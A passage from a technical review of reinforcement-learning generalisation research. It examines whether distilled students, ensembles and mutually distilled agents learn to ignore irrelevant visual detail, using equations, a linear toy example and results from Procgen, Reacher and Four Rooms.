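A student can ignore either more or less than its teacher in the linear example from the previous section, where the policy outputs $(w + v \cdot u_i)\,s$ on level $i$, $s$ is the right action and $u_i$ is the level's decoration. Suppose the teacher relies on the decoration alone, with $w = 0$ and $v \cdot u_i = 1$ on each of nine training levels. It acts perfectly in training but outputs zero on a new level whose decoration is at right angles to the others. A student that starts from zero and is trained on the teacher's correct outputs ends up at $w = 0.9$, so it outputs 90 per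 cent of the right action on the new level. A teacher that ignores decoration, with $w = 1$ and $v = 0$, gives the same outputs on the training images and so produces the same student, which does worse than this teacher on the new level.

### Moving targets and temporal differences

One explanation is that the teacher's early training harms its network in ways that later training doesn't undo. As an agent improves, it visits different states and its value estimates change, so its training data and targets keep shifting. In *Transient Non-stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Igl, Farquhar and colleagues argued that what a network learns early on leaves lasting traces in its representation, even after its behaviour has changed. They also found this effect in image classification, where networks trained first on wrong labels and then on correct ones nearly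 matched the training accuracy of networks trained only on correct labels, but did worse on new images. A distilled student avoids this problem because its targets stay fixed. Igl and colleagues' method transfers the policy into a fresh network several times during training, and it raised scores on unseen Procgen levels.

In their 2022 paper *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues attributed poor generalization to temporal-difference learning, which adjusts a network's value estimate $V(s_t)$ towards $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, the reward just received plus the network's own discounted estimate for the next state. They argued that this makes the network fit sharp jumps in the value function early in training. The network then learns to treat similar states as unrelated, so less of what it learns about one state carries over to another.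 Distillation needs no value function, and their distilled students did better on new Procgen levels and were more robust to perturbed inputs. The robustness result is more relevant to distractors, since perturbing the input can leave the level's layout unchanged.

A student avoids both problems, so a higher score doesn't show which one held the teacher back. Under either explanation, a fresh network should also generalise better in many respects, not only in tolerating irrelevant detail such as backgrounds.

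### Merging specialised teachers

Guillet, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Distillation as a State Representation Bottleneck in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an explanation for how a student could ignore irrelevant detail that its teachers use. They trained one teacher per level and distilled them all into a single student. Each teacher can rely on quirks of its own level, but the student has to reproduce all the teachers with one set of weights, so a cue that works on only one level is of little use to it.

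Their first test used a simulated pendulum that the agent must swing upright. Three numbers describe its state: the sine and cosine of its angle, and its speed of rotation. Guillet and colleagues added 27 more:

- ten mixtures of the three true numbers, with a different recipe on each level
- ten mixtures with the same recipe on every level, plus a little noise
- three copies of other inputs, chosen anew for each level
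- four inputs of pure noise.

They trained teachers on 12 such levels, merged them into one student and repeated this 150 times. To find out which inputs mattered, they measured how much each network's output changed when each input changed slightly. The teachers ignored the pure noise but relied on the level-specific mixtures and the copies as well as the three numbers of the true state. The student relied almost entirely on the true state. Four teachers were enough for most of this filtering, but the student needed more than four levels before its average score on new levels matched the teachers' scores on the levels they were trained on.

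The student's representation also grouped states by their best action. A linear classifier predicted the best action from a teacher's last hidden layer with 91.3 per cent accuracy. For students copied from 2, 6, 12 and 24 teachers, the accuracy was 91.6, 93.7, 95.4 and 95.8 per cent. Copying from two teachers made almost no difference, which fits the idea that the variety of teachers matters more than starting from a fresh network.

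Guillet and colleagues then tested policies that work from images, using five Atari games and three Procgen games. For each Procgen game, they merged 50 teachers, each trained on a single level. They disturbed small parts of the image, recorded how much the network's output changed, scaled the resulting map to run from 0 to 1 and counted the pixels above 0.05. The count fell from 616 to 84 in the Atari game Carnival and from 148 to 68 in Pong. The drops were proportionally smaller in Procgen, from 727 to 460 in BigFish and from 2,628 to 2,116 in Jumper. CoinRun showed no clear change, going from 1,497 to 1,443 with a standard deviation of about 200.

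A lower count doesn't show that the student ignores the background. The count measures how many pixels matter, not which ones, and the agent in Song and colleagues' Sonic experiment that saw only the scoreboard would have had a very low count. Because of the scaling, the count also falls if the network becomes more sensitive to one spot and its response elsewhere stays the same. The Atari results are also hard to attribute to a filter on level-specific cues. Images from Carnival and Pong have nothing in common, so their teachers never give the student conflicting targets for the same cue, yet these games show some of the largest drops.

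The student completed more than half of 100 unseen CoinRun levels, largely by running right and jumping as soon as it could. Most of its failures were collisions with enemies. It may have learned to ignore the scenery, but it also ignored the enemies. In BigFish and Jumper, almost no agent succeeded on new levels.

These experiments compare a student that has learned from many levels with teachers that have each seen only one. Some of the student's advantage must come from the extra levels, since ordinary agents also rely less on scenery when they train on more levels. In the linear example, the whole advantage comes from the extra levels, because a student of nine single-level teachers ends up with the same policy as an agent trained directly on all nine. Hilton and colleagues' ordinary CoinRun agents completed 63 per cent of unseen levels after training on 100, though with far more practice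 than Guillet and colleagues' teachers had. So it's doubtful that combining single-level teachers worked better than training one agent on all the levels would have.

### Averaging many students

Weltevrede, Zanger and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, trained several students from a single teacher. The students learn from the same images and differ only in their random initial weights, and the ensemble acts on the average of their outputs. Weltevrede and colleagues proved a limit on how far such an ensemble can fall short of the best possible return on unseen levels.

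The theory covers levels that differ by a symmetry. In the main example, Reacher, a two-jointed robot arm has to bring its hand to a target, and its shoulder can be anywhere on a circle around the target. The state consists of six coordinates, two each for the shoulder, elbow and hand, measured from the target. Rotating the whole scene around the target changes these coordinates but not the forces the joints need.

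The set of all rotations forms a group $G$, which means that any rotation can be undone and that two in a row equal a single rotation. The notation $\psi(g)s$ means the state $s$ after rotation $g$. The theory assumes that the optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies $\pi^*(\psi(g)s) = \pi^*(s)$, and that every state this policy reaches on a test level is a rotated copy of a state it reaches in training. The training levels cover only a finite subgroup $B$ of the rotations, such as the four quarter turns.

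How well $B$ covers $G$ is measured by

$$\kappa = \max_{g \in G}\ \min_{b \in B}\ \|\psi(g) - \psi(b)\|_{\mathrm{op}} .$$

The norm is the greatest distance between the two results when both transformations act on the same vector of length 1. $\kappa$ is the largest distance from any test rotation to its nearest training rotation. For $n$ evenly spaced training rotations, $\kappa = 2\sin(90^\circ/n)$, which is 1.41 for two, 0.77 for four and 0.39 for eight.

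The central step is a lemma that Gerken and Kessel published in 2024 in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*. It concerns an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks, trained on a squared-error loss with data that contain every state in all its $B$-rotated versions. If $\bar\pi$ is the ensemble's output, then

$$|\bar\pi(s) - \bar\pi(\psi(g)s)| \le \kappa\, C(s)$$

for every state $s$ and every rotation $g$, where $C(s)$ doesn't depend on $g$.

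This holds because the average output of such networks on a new input is a weighted sum of the training targets, with weights that depend on how similar the new input is to each training input. If the new input is turned by 90 degrees, it resembles the quarter-turned versions of the inputs it resembled before. Those versions are in the training data with the same targets, so the sum doesn't change. The ensemble is therefore exactly invariant to quarter turns, even on inputs far from its training data. A 30-degree turn has no exact match in the data, but it is close to a turn that does, and the networks are smooth, which limits how much the output changes. A single network has no such guarantee, because its random initial weights make it respond differently to different directions, and these differences cancel only when averaged across the ensemble.

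The rest of the proof turns invariance into return. The teacher has to be optimal on the training levels, though it can be arbitrarily bad elsewhere, and the students train on every state it meets there until they match it exactly. The infinite ensemble then takes the optimal action in every training state. Since each test state is a rotated training state with the same optimal action, its error there is at most $\kappa$ times a constant. A real ensemble has $N$ members, and an average of $N$ independent draws strays from the true mean by an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. Writing $J$ for expected return and $\hat\pi$ for the real ensemble, Weltevrede and colleagues obtain, with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$,

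$$J^{\pi^*} - J^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{L_R}{(1-\gamma)\big(1 - \gamma L_T(1 + L_{\hat\pi})\big)} \left( \kappa\, \bar C_\Theta + \frac{\bar C_\Sigma(\epsilon)}{\sqrt N} \right).$$

The constants $\bar C_\Theta$ and $\bar C_\Sigma$ depend on the network, the data and the states the optimal policy visits, and $\bar C_\Sigma$ also depends on the initial weights and on $\epsilon$. Using a hundred students instead of one cuts the second term to a tenth but doesn't change the first. Training on more rotations is the only way to reduce $\kappa$.

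The fraction in front describes how errors in action turn into lost return. $L_R$ limits how quickly the reward can change when the state or action changes slightly, $L_T$ does the same for the next state, and $L_{\hat\pi}$ for the students' actions. Collisions break the assumption that these limits exist, because a tiny difference in position decides whether the arm hits something. The bound also requires $\gamma L_T(1 + L_{\hat\pi}) < 1$, so that small errors die out over time. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L_T = 1$, $L_{\hat\pi}$ must be below about 0.01, so the policy can barely respond to the state. With $L_T = 0.5$, the limit is about 1.

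The theorem also assumes that the policy outputs a single number with no randomness and that the network is infinitely wide, which no real network is. Weltevrede and colleagues accept that the bound may be too loose to be informative in a given task. They use it mainly as a reason to train several students and to train them on as varied a set of states from the training levels as possible.

### Tests on a robot arm and a grid of rooms

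The Reacher experiment drops some of the idealised assumptions. The students are small networks that output two forces, and the reward jumps when the hand reaches the target. All the students scored about 1.17 on the training levels. The table gives the mean return on unseen shoulder positions over 20 runs, with standard deviations.

| Students in the ensemble | Training rotations | $\kappa$ | Return on unseen positions |
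|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.39 ± 0.08 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.78 ± 0.11 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.39 | 1.11 ± 0.07 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.86 ± 0.08 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.98 ± 0.13 |

Adding rotations and adding students both helped, but doubling the rotations from four to eight helped a single student more than adding 99 other students did. With four rotations, the shortfall from 1.17 fell from 0.39 for one student to 0.19 for a hundred. If the shortfall depended only on the $1/\sqrt N$ term, it would have fallen to a tenth of its original size.

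None of these students generalised better than its teacher. Weltevrede and colleagues wrote the teacher by hand. It applies one pair of forces for 12 steps and another pair after that, regardless of the arm's position. It is therefore perfectly invariant to rotation and, by symmetry, would do equally well from any point on the circle. The student trained on two rotations lost two-thirds of the teacher's return. The experiment therefore shows how much of a teacher's invariance a student keeps, and students lost most of it when the training data had little variety.

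In a second version of Reacher, the arm's starting pose varied too. A student trained on four levels scored 0.39 on new ones. Adding 12 starting poses chosen to complete the symmetry raised this to 0.48, and adding 12 random poses instead raised it to 0.49. Any kind of variety seems to have been enough, so added variety may also help in tasks without a neat symmetry, but the theorem only partly explains the improvement.

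The Four Rooms experiment compares students with a teacher that learned by reinforcement learning. An agent must find a goal in a grid of four connected rooms, and levels differ in the positions of the doorways, the agent and the goal. The teacher was trained with PPO on 200 levels for 8 million steps. An exploring agent wandered for up to 50 steps at the start of the teacher's episodes, so the teacher trained from many different positions. The teacher scored 0.92 on the training levels and 0.74 on 200 unseen levels.

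Weltevrede and colleagues gave the students 500,000 states from one of three sources: the teacher's ordinary play, its play after a random detour, or an equal mixture of its ordinary play and the exploring agent's play. The two more varied sources gave significantly better scores on unseen levels, and an ensemble of ten students did better than a single student with every source. In one of these comparisons, the teacher scored 0.74, a single student 0.72 and an ensemble of ten 0.84. The difference between the teacher and the single student is within normal variation, so the improvement there came from averaging rather than from copying alone. Training the teacher took about two hours and each student only about ten minutes, and collecting states after random detours added only about 12 per cent to the number of steps in the environment.

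The choice of targets mattered as much as the choice of states. Behaviour cloning on the mixed set scored only 0.15 with one student and 0.20 with ten, because half of the recorded actions came from the exploring agent, which wasn't trying to reach the goal. Distillation did well on the same states with the teacher's probabilities as targets.

### From coordinates to pixels

Neither of these tasks contains visual distractors. The Reacher policy receives six coordinates and no image. The Four Rooms levels differ in doorways, starting points and goals, all of which affect the best action. The experiments show that an ensemble of distilled students can generalise better than its teacher, but they apply to backgrounds only by analogy.

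In the analogy, a change of background takes the place of a rotation, and $\kappa$ becomes the distance from an unseen background to the nearest one in training. Some changes to an image fit the theory, such as swapping the red and green channels, which is easy to undo. Pasting a video frame over the background can't be undone because the old background is lost, so these changes don't form a group. Distance between images is also a poor guide, because two street scenes can differ at almost every pixel. $\kappa$ might therefore stay large however many street scenes the agent had trained on.

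The advice to use more varied states doesn't help on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, because additional training states only show the robot in new poses against the same background.

Averaging carries over better. For any $N$ policies and any two images $o$ and $\tilde o$ of the same state, the triangle inequality gives

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\Big(\tfrac1N \sum_k \pi_k(\cdot \mid o),\ \tfrac1N \sum_k \pi_k(\cdot \mid \tilde o)\Big) \le \frac1N \sum_k D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi_k(\cdot \mid o), \pi_k(\cdot \mid \tilde o)\big) ,$$

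without any need for symmetry, infinite width or an optimal teacher. A change of background never moves the ensemble's action probabilities further than it moves its members' on average. Suppose each of ten students changes its action completely in front of one unfamiliar background, a different one for each student. Changing from the training background to any of these ten moves the ensemble's probabilities by only 0.1. But if all ten students have picked up the same false cue, the ensemble changes its action as completely as each of them does. Students of one teacher, trained on the same images, could easily share a cue.

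### Inheriting a reliance on the background

A student can learn to rely on the same distractor as its teacher even if the teacher's outputs never show that reliance. If every distillation image with a red background also has a coin on the right, going right is correct in all of them. The student may then learn on its own to go right whenever the background is red, as the teacher did.

If the images also include a red background with the coin on the left, the teacher's habit makes it run the wrong way, and the student learns this as the right answer. In the linear example, the teacher that relies only on decoration outputs zero on images from a tenth, unfamiliar level. Adding those images lowers the student's $w$ from 0.90 to 0.82. If the teacher had ignored decoration, the same images would have raised $w$ to 0.91. More varied images therefore help only if the teacher acts well on them.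 In Four Rooms it probably did, because its own training had included random detours.

Merging specialists removes a cue by itself only if the cue changes from one teacher to the next. The timer in Sonic advances on every level, so every teacher could use it and so could their student. Guillet and colleagues mixed ten pendulum inputs in the same way on every level, and the student dropped them even though they were available to every teacher. However, unlike a clearly legible timer, those inputs were noisy versions of numbers that the student also received in clean form, so the originals were more useful to it.

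The loss can also pass on background information directly. In their image experiments, Guillet and colleagues trained the student to match its teachers' actions and to retain the information in the teachers' image features. If those features represent the scenery, this second term favours a student encoder that represents it too, even if the actions don't depend on it.

Some forms of distillation let the student learn from reward while it copies, so it can correct its teacher's mistakes. *Proximal Policy Distillation* (2024) compares one such method with ordinary distillation on Atari, Procgen and simulated robots, and reports that the method produces better students and is more robust to flaws in what they copy. But reward can't reveal that a student relies on a background that never changes. One remedy is to add data augmentation to distillation, by showing the student a recoloured image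 and training it to match the teacher's output for the original.

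## Does invariance emerge when two agents learn from each other?

A student that copies a frozen teacher can also copy its mistakes. Mutual distillation instead trains two agents together, each learning from reward and from the other. Xie and colleagues argue that the penalty for disagreeing leads both agents to ignore distractors, even though nobody alters the training images or marks any part of them as irrelevant. Their agents score higher on unseen levels, but it is much less clear that invariance is the reason.

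### Peers trained under different physics

Mutual distillation began in image classification. Zhao and Hospedales (2021) brought it to reinforcement learning in *Robust Domain Randomised Reinforcement Learning through Peer-to-Peer Distillation*. They wanted to solve a problem with domain randomisation, which trains a robot policy in many randomly varied simulators so that it will cope with a new one. When they widened the range of simulators, a PPO agent's return in a held-out simulator first rose and then fell, because some variety made the agent more robust but too much kept it from learning the task.

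Their remedy was to give each agent its own simulator. In every round, each of $K$ agents draws a random combination of wind, gravity, friction, body mass and starting position, plays there for a while, and then minimises

$$\mathcal L_i = \mathcal L_{\mathrm{PPO}} + \frac{\alpha}{K-1} \sum_{k \ne i} \mathbb E_s\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_k(\cdot \mid s)) \big] ,$$

where the states $s$ come from agent $i$'s own play. The agents share their network weights but not their recorded experience. They all start from the same weights, so any disagreement comes from having played in different conditions.

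Zhao and Hospedales trained pairs of agents on five simulated robots, with eight runs per method. In training, the pairs did about as well as four other methods or slightly better. In simulators that varied more than the training ones, they generally did better. On two of the robots, the researchers also changed the amount of randomisation in training. PPO's test return dropped quickly once randomisation passed about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the pairs' return held up until randomisation was much higher.

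They then checked whether an ordinary regulariser would have the same effect. On a simulated humanoid, they penalised a single agent for departing from its own previous policy, and it did worse than the peers. On a two-legged walker, they trained PPO with 11 strengths of entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. A moderate bonus improved the test return, and a large one stopped the agent from learning. The peers scored higher in the test simulator while their entropy was relatively low, so their advantage there did not come simply from choosing actions more randomly.

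None of this involves visual distractors, because the policies are small networks that receive measurements of the robot's body, not images. Friction and mass also affect which action is best, so a policy that acts the same way under every friction setting is a compromise. The background doesn't affect which action is best, so a policy can ignore it without performing worse.

### Two agents and a coin

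Xie and colleagues extend the idea to images, and their coin game shows how it is supposed to work. Suppose the coin is on the right in all of agent A's red levels and on the left in all of agent B's. A can collect every coin on a red level by going right whenever it sees red, and B can do so by going left. If both use these rules, they disagree on every red image and are penalised. They would earn the same reward by following the coin, but they would also agree, so the combined loss would be lower.

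The argument depends on the agents having learned different false cues, because two agents that rely on the same false cue can agree perfectly. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this. They compare mutual distillation to peer review, in which a claim that convinces people with different perspectives is more likely to be true, but add that everyone can still be mistaken, as when most people believed the sun went around the earth.

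If A's and B's levels went into a single training set, the colour red would no longer predict where the coin is. An agent trained on that set would have no reason to use the colour, even without a second agent to learn from. The coin game therefore shows at most that mutual distillation can achieve what pooling the data would have achieved.

### The algorithm step by step

Xie and colleagues first published this work as *The Meta-Representation Hypothesis*, their name for the conjecture that mutual distillation helps agents to represent the underlying task instead of its appearance. The algorithm adds one term to PPO. For each recorded action, PPO computes the ratio $\rho_t$ of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and an estimate $\hat A_t$ of how much better than expected the action turned out. It then maximises

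$$\mathbb E\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big] .$$

The clip function limits the ratio to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising a good action's probability by more than 20% does not increase the objective further. The reinforcement learning loss $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the negative of this objective, plus any other terms the PPO implementation uses.

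Training with two agents repeats these steps:

1. Each agent plays the training levels with its current policy and stores its own images, actions and rewards.
2. Each agent's loss $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{RL}}^{(i)}$ is computed from its own data.
3. The disagreement is computed as $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{KL}}^{(i)} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{3-i} \,\|\, \pi_i)$, where $3-i$ is simply the number of the other agent.
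4. The two are added to give $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{RL}}^{(i)} + \alpha \mathcal L_{\mathrm{KL}}^{(i)}$.
5. The optimiser averages the two agents' totals and takes a gradient step.

If $\alpha$ is zero, the result is two unrelated PPO agents. A very large $\alpha$ pushes the agents to agree whether or not they play well.

The KL term puts the policies in the reverse of the order that Zhao and Hospedales used, which affects how confident the agents become. If a peer gives two actions the probabilities $(0.9, 0.1)$, an agent with $(0.99, 0.01)$ receives a penalty of 0.14, while one with $(0.8, 0.2)$ receives 0.04. The penalty for overconfidence is therefore about four times the penalty for a similar amount of caution. Xie and colleagues note that mutual learning in image classification raises the entropy of each network's output, and they see this as part of why it generalises better. Higher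 entropy becomes a problem when they measure robustness by KL divergence.

### Both agents play the same levels

In the Procgen experiments, both agents train on the same 500 levels, so if scenery on one of these levels predicts the right move, it does so for both of them. The agents play differently because they start from different random weights, and Xie and colleagues rely on this to supply the different perspectives. This may be enough, since networks with different starting weights can respond differently to unfamiliar images, which is why averaging ten students helped in Four Rooms. But the penalty applies to images from training, where the same actions earn reward for both agents.

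In the linear example from the earlier sections, suppose two agents with different starting weights train to completion on the same $n$ levels, with squared error replacing the reward loss and squared disagreement replacing the KL term. Updates from either loss change an agent's weights only by a linear combination of the $n$ training inputs $(1, u_i)$, where $u_i$ is the decoration of level $i$. From each starting point, only one reachable set of weights is right on all $n$ levels, and both losses are zero when both agents reach theirs. Each agent therefore ends up with the weights it would have reached without the penalty.

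The penalty matters if the agents train on different levels, but its effect depends on whose weights it changes. The table shows the result for agents that start from zero, with $\alpha = 1$. The number $w$ is the share of the right action that the policy outputs on a new level.

| Training | $w$ |
|---|---|
| One agent, 9 levels | 0.90 |
| Two agents, the same 9 levels | 0.90 |
| Two agents, 9 different levels each, penalty updates both agents | 0.95 |
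| Two agents, 9 different levels each, penalty updates only the agent that collected the image | 0.82 |
| One agent, all 18 levels | 0.95 |

When the penalty on A's images also updates B, B learns the right actions on levels it never played. Both agents become correct on all $2n$ levels and reach $w = 2n/(2n+1)$, the same value as one agent trained on all of them. When the penalty on A's images updates only A, as in Zhao and Hospedales' method, the result is worse than training alone. B has never learned A's levels, so its actions there are too small, which lowers A's $w$ to $n/(n+1+\alpha)$. A's weight on the decoration shrinks in the same proportion, so its actions get smaller but rely on the decoration as much as before, relative to the state.

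Xie and colleagues' first description of the algorithm doesn't specify whether the gradient of one agent's KL term also reaches the other agent. This makes no difference in the linear example when the agents share levels, because the penalty has no effect either way.

The hypothesis could still hold for deep networks, which differ from this example in two ways. The order in which they learn features can affect the solution they reach, and a reinforcement learning agent rarely fits its training levels perfectly. A penalty that disappears by the end of training could therefore still steer the agents away from a false cue early on, though experiments would have to show this.

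### Returns on unseen levels

Xie and colleagues trained agents on the hard version of Procgen for 50 million steps, with three runs per method. They report that mutual distillation consistently gave higher returns on unseen levels than PPO, with especially large gains in Bigfish, Dodgeball and Fruitbot. They aimed to show that the added distillation term helps, and they don't claim the best results on the benchmark.

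Fifty million steps is a quarter of the training that Cobbe and colleagues gave their agents on the hard levels. Many agents are probably still improving at that point, so a method that only speeds up learning would also score higher on unseen levels.

Two agents also play twice as many games as one. To check whether this explained the improvement, Xie and colleagues trained a single PPO agent with double the model size, batch size and number of environment steps, and compared it with mutual distillation in Bigfish, Dodgeball, Fruitbot and Starpilot. In Fruitbot, the larger PPO agent nearly matched mutual distillation on the training levels by the end of training but remained far behind on unseen ones. This is the best evidence that mutual distillation specifically improves generalisation.

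The comparison covers only one game, with three runs per method. An agent that does well on unseen Fruitbot levels may have learned to handle new layouts rather than to ignore scenery. The benefit also may not require a second learner. Work by Igl and colleagues on Procgen suggests that a single agent might gain as much by repeatedly transferring its policy into a fresh network.

The improvement carries over to at least one algorithm besides PPO. Xie and colleagues added the same term to Simple Policy Optimization, a related algorithm from the same group, and its returns on unseen levels rose in the same four games. They had singled out three of those games for large gains with PPO, so the test doesn't show how common the effect is across Procgen.

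### How much the policy changes when the image changes

Xie and colleagues also tested the trained policies on altered images, passing each frame separately through 100 random convolutional layers. A convolution replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it, and random weights change the colours and textures while leaving objects roughly where they were. The researchers measured the KL divergence between the action probabilities before and after each alteration, then averaged it over the 100 layers. The table gives the mean over 100 consecutive steps of play.

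| Game | PPO | PPO with mutual distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 6.15 | 3.91 |
| Bossfight | 8.19 | 0.32 |
| Caveflyer | 8.60 | 1.38 |
| Chaser | 14.40 | 4.66 |
| Climber | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Coinrun | 1.70 | 1.57 |
| Dodgeball | 0.09 | 1.29 |
| Fruitbot | 6.41 | 1.22 |
| Miner | 12.44 | 2.08 |

The divergence falls in most of these games, by a factor of about 26 in Bossfight. By Pinsker's inequality, Bossfight's divergence of 0.32 implies an average total variation of at most 0.40, so the policy can't be changing its actions completely on most altered frames. The same bound is uninformative for Miner because it exceeds 1, the maximum possible total variation.

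In Dodgeball, by contrast, mutual distillation made the policy much more sensitive to the altered images, yet this is one of the games in which distillation raised the return most. That is hard to explain if lower sensitivity was the reason for the higher return. PPO's figure is most likely very low because its agent had learned little and gave similar probabilities to the actions whatever it saw, which made it invariant in the same way as a policy that always moves right.

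The other differences could also arise without any change in which parts of the image the agents rely on. A policy network computes a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing all the scores by ten leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged on every image. But if an alteration to the image moved two probabilities from $(0.99, 0.01)$ to $(0.01, 0.99)$ before the division, it moves them from $(0.61, 0.39)$ to $(0.39, 0.61)$ afterward, and the KL divergence falls from 4.5 to 0.10. This drop is larger than the one in Bossfight, even though the network still relies on exactly the same parts of the image.

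The size of the PPO figures suggests that confidence matters here. Procgen offers 15 actions. If an agent responded to every altered image by choosing among them with equal probability, the divergence from its clean policy to its altered one would be at most $\ln 15 \approx 2.7$. Six of the nine PPO figures are above that, so on altered images these agents must often have given almost no probability to actions they favoured on the clean ones. Several of the figures for mutual distillation lie between 1 and 2.1, which is consistent with an agent that largely loses track of the game when the colours change but becomes unsure instead of confidently wrong. Such an agent may well behave better than a confidently wrong one, but it would not be invariant to the change in colours.

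Xie and colleagues measured how much the policies changed on the altered images, not how well the agents played while seeing them. Their standard deviations describe variation from step to step, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

They also plotted the encoder's outputs for altered versions of Bigfish frames with t-SNE, which draws long lists of numbers as points in two dimensions and tries to keep similar ones close together. The points from mutual distillation formed a tighter cluster than those from PPO. The same happened when they varied brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, so the effect isn't limited to random convolutions. But a tight cluster means little unless its spread is compared with the distance between frames from different situations, as in Luo and colleagues' denoising factor.

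Both tests recolour the whole image at once. Neither puts a new picture behind the objects, a change that greatly reduced the performance of robot policies in the Distracting Control Suite. A policy could handle any change of tint and still react to a background shape that looks like a coin.

### Retraining on frozen encoders

Xie and colleagues tested whether mutual distillation improves the encoder or only makes the final probabilities less extreme. They froze the encoders trained with mutual distillation and with PPO, then trained new policies on top of them. On unseen levels, the new Bigfish policy scored 22.67 with the mutual distillation encoder and 0.19 with the PPO encoder. In Fruitbot, the scores were 11.22 and −0.39.

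Rescaling the action scores can't explain differences this large, because the new policies learned their own scores from scratch. Mutual distillation must have changed what the encoder represents. This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the KL measurements.

The change may still have little to do with distractors. On the easier Procgen levels, Keshari's random players averaged 0.84 in Bigfish and −2.66 in Fruitbot. The comparison is rough because the difficulty setting differs, but a score of 0.19 in Bigfish suggests that the policy had barely learned to play. Scores on the training levels would help show why, since an encoder that represented the fish along with too much scenery should still support good play there, where the scenery is familiar, while one that had never learned to represent the fish properly would fail everywhere. If the PPO encoder also did badly on the training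 levels, the experiment would show that mutual distillation produces a more useful encoder, but not that the encoder is more invariant.

### What else a peer changes

Xie and colleagues raise the main alternative explanation themselves, which is that the extra information each agent receives from the other could improve its score without making it more robust to irrelevant detail. The doubled PPO agent partly addresses this, because it had as much experience as the pair but no second policy to imitate.

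Imitating a peer can help an agent learn a task that it fails to learn alone. Zhao and Hospedales trained agents to control a simulated four-legged robot, with each agent collecting only 2,048 steps between updates. PPO alone failed to learn, two peers succeeded, and four did better still. Larger groups were no longer reliably better when the researchers held the total number of steps constant, which left each member of a larger group with fewer steps. On the two robots they examined, gradients varied less from batch to batch with a peer than without one. Steadier gradients would help in Procgen too, raising the return on both training and unseen levels.

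A peer may also change what the agent sees. The KL term discourages overconfidence, so it can keep an agent trying actions that PPO would have abandoned and lead it into a wider range of situations. Jesson and Jiang suspected that PPO generalises poorly on Procgen because it explores too little, and the students in Four Rooms did better when their training images came from more varied play. If this explanation is right, the improvement in generalisation is real, but an entropy bonus or another exploration method might achieve it with one agent. Zhao and Hospedales' test with 11 bonuses counts against this explanation for a walking robot. However, results from a robot pushed by the wind are weak evidence about mazes, where finding the exit may depend on having tried an unlikely turn.

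Another possibility is that imitation regularizes the network no matter which policy it imitates. A network trained on its own earlier outputs can overfit less, although after too many rounds it underfits. Zhao and Hospedales' humanoid did better when it learned from a peer than when it was penalized for departing from its own old policy. But PPO already limits how far the policy moves in each update, so that penalty may have added little. A copy of the agent from much earlier in training, or a slowly updated average of its weights, would be a more demanding comparison.

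These explanations and the one that Xie and colleagues prefer could all be true. Lower confidence could explain much of the fall in KL divergence, for example, while faster learning or wider exploration explains the higher return. The two results support the claim about invariance only if they have the same cause, and in Dodgeball they conflict.

### A method that rewards disturbance

The same group's *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trains two agents together on Procgen and reports higher returns on unseen levels. But here each agent is rewarded for producing differences in representation that change the other's policy in a given state, and for keeping its own policy stable against the same kind of disturbance.

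One method penalises disagreement between peers and the other encourages each agent to disrupt its opponent, so agreement can't be what they have in common. The adversarial method promotes policy invariance more directly, because it trains each policy to keep its actions steady when the representation changes. In that respect it resembles the noise that Zelezetsky and colleagues add to the encoder's output. The adversarial method works against distractors only if an opponent's disturbances resemble those a new background would cause.

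Mutual distillation includes no such training. If both methods improve generalisation, they may do so for different reasons, or because adding a second agent has a more general benefit, such as more varied training signals. Higher returns from the adversarial method therefore don't confirm the explanation offered for mutual distillation.

### Experiments that could decide

The coin game could test the hypothesis directly. In one condition, red would predict "right" for agent A and "left" for agent B. In the other, it would predict "right" for both. If conflicting cues are the cause, mutual distillation should reduce the agents' reliance on colour in the first condition but not in the second. An improvement in the second would need another explanation. Comparing the pair with a single agent trained on both agents' levels would show whether learning from a peer helps beyond the extra data.

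On Procgen, researchers could split the 500 levels into two sets of 250 and give one set to each agent. The agents would then be more likely to learn different false cues, so the hypothesis predicts that mutual distillation would reduce sensitivity to scenery more than when both agents play all 500. Each agent would also learn indirectly about levels it hadn't played, so the comparison needs single agents trained on 250 and on 500 levels. If the pair with separate levels did no better than one agent with all 500, the benefit could be due to pooling experience from both sets of levels.

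These tests should draw the same state with different artwork, keeping the layout fixed. The total variation distance between the resulting action probabilities would measure the policy's invariance, and the return would measure how well the policy performs the task.

The entropy explanation would be the easiest to check because it requires no new training. Researchers could multiply the action scores of the saved PPO and mutual distillation agents by a separate constant for each, chosen so that both had the same average entropy on a common set of clean frames. They could then alter those frames and measure again how much each policy changes. If the difference in Bossfight largely disappeared, it came from confidence. If it remained, the mutually distilled policy would be less sensitive to the altered colours for some other reason, and the case for invariance would be considerably stronger.

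## Is a policy that ignores irrelevant detail proven to generalise better?

Xie and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem, which they describe as the first proof that robustness to irrelevant features improves generalisation. The theorem doesn't prove this, because leaving robustness out of it gives a stronger guarantee. The claim is still true in a limited sense, which a short separate argument proves.

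### From training return to return on all renderings

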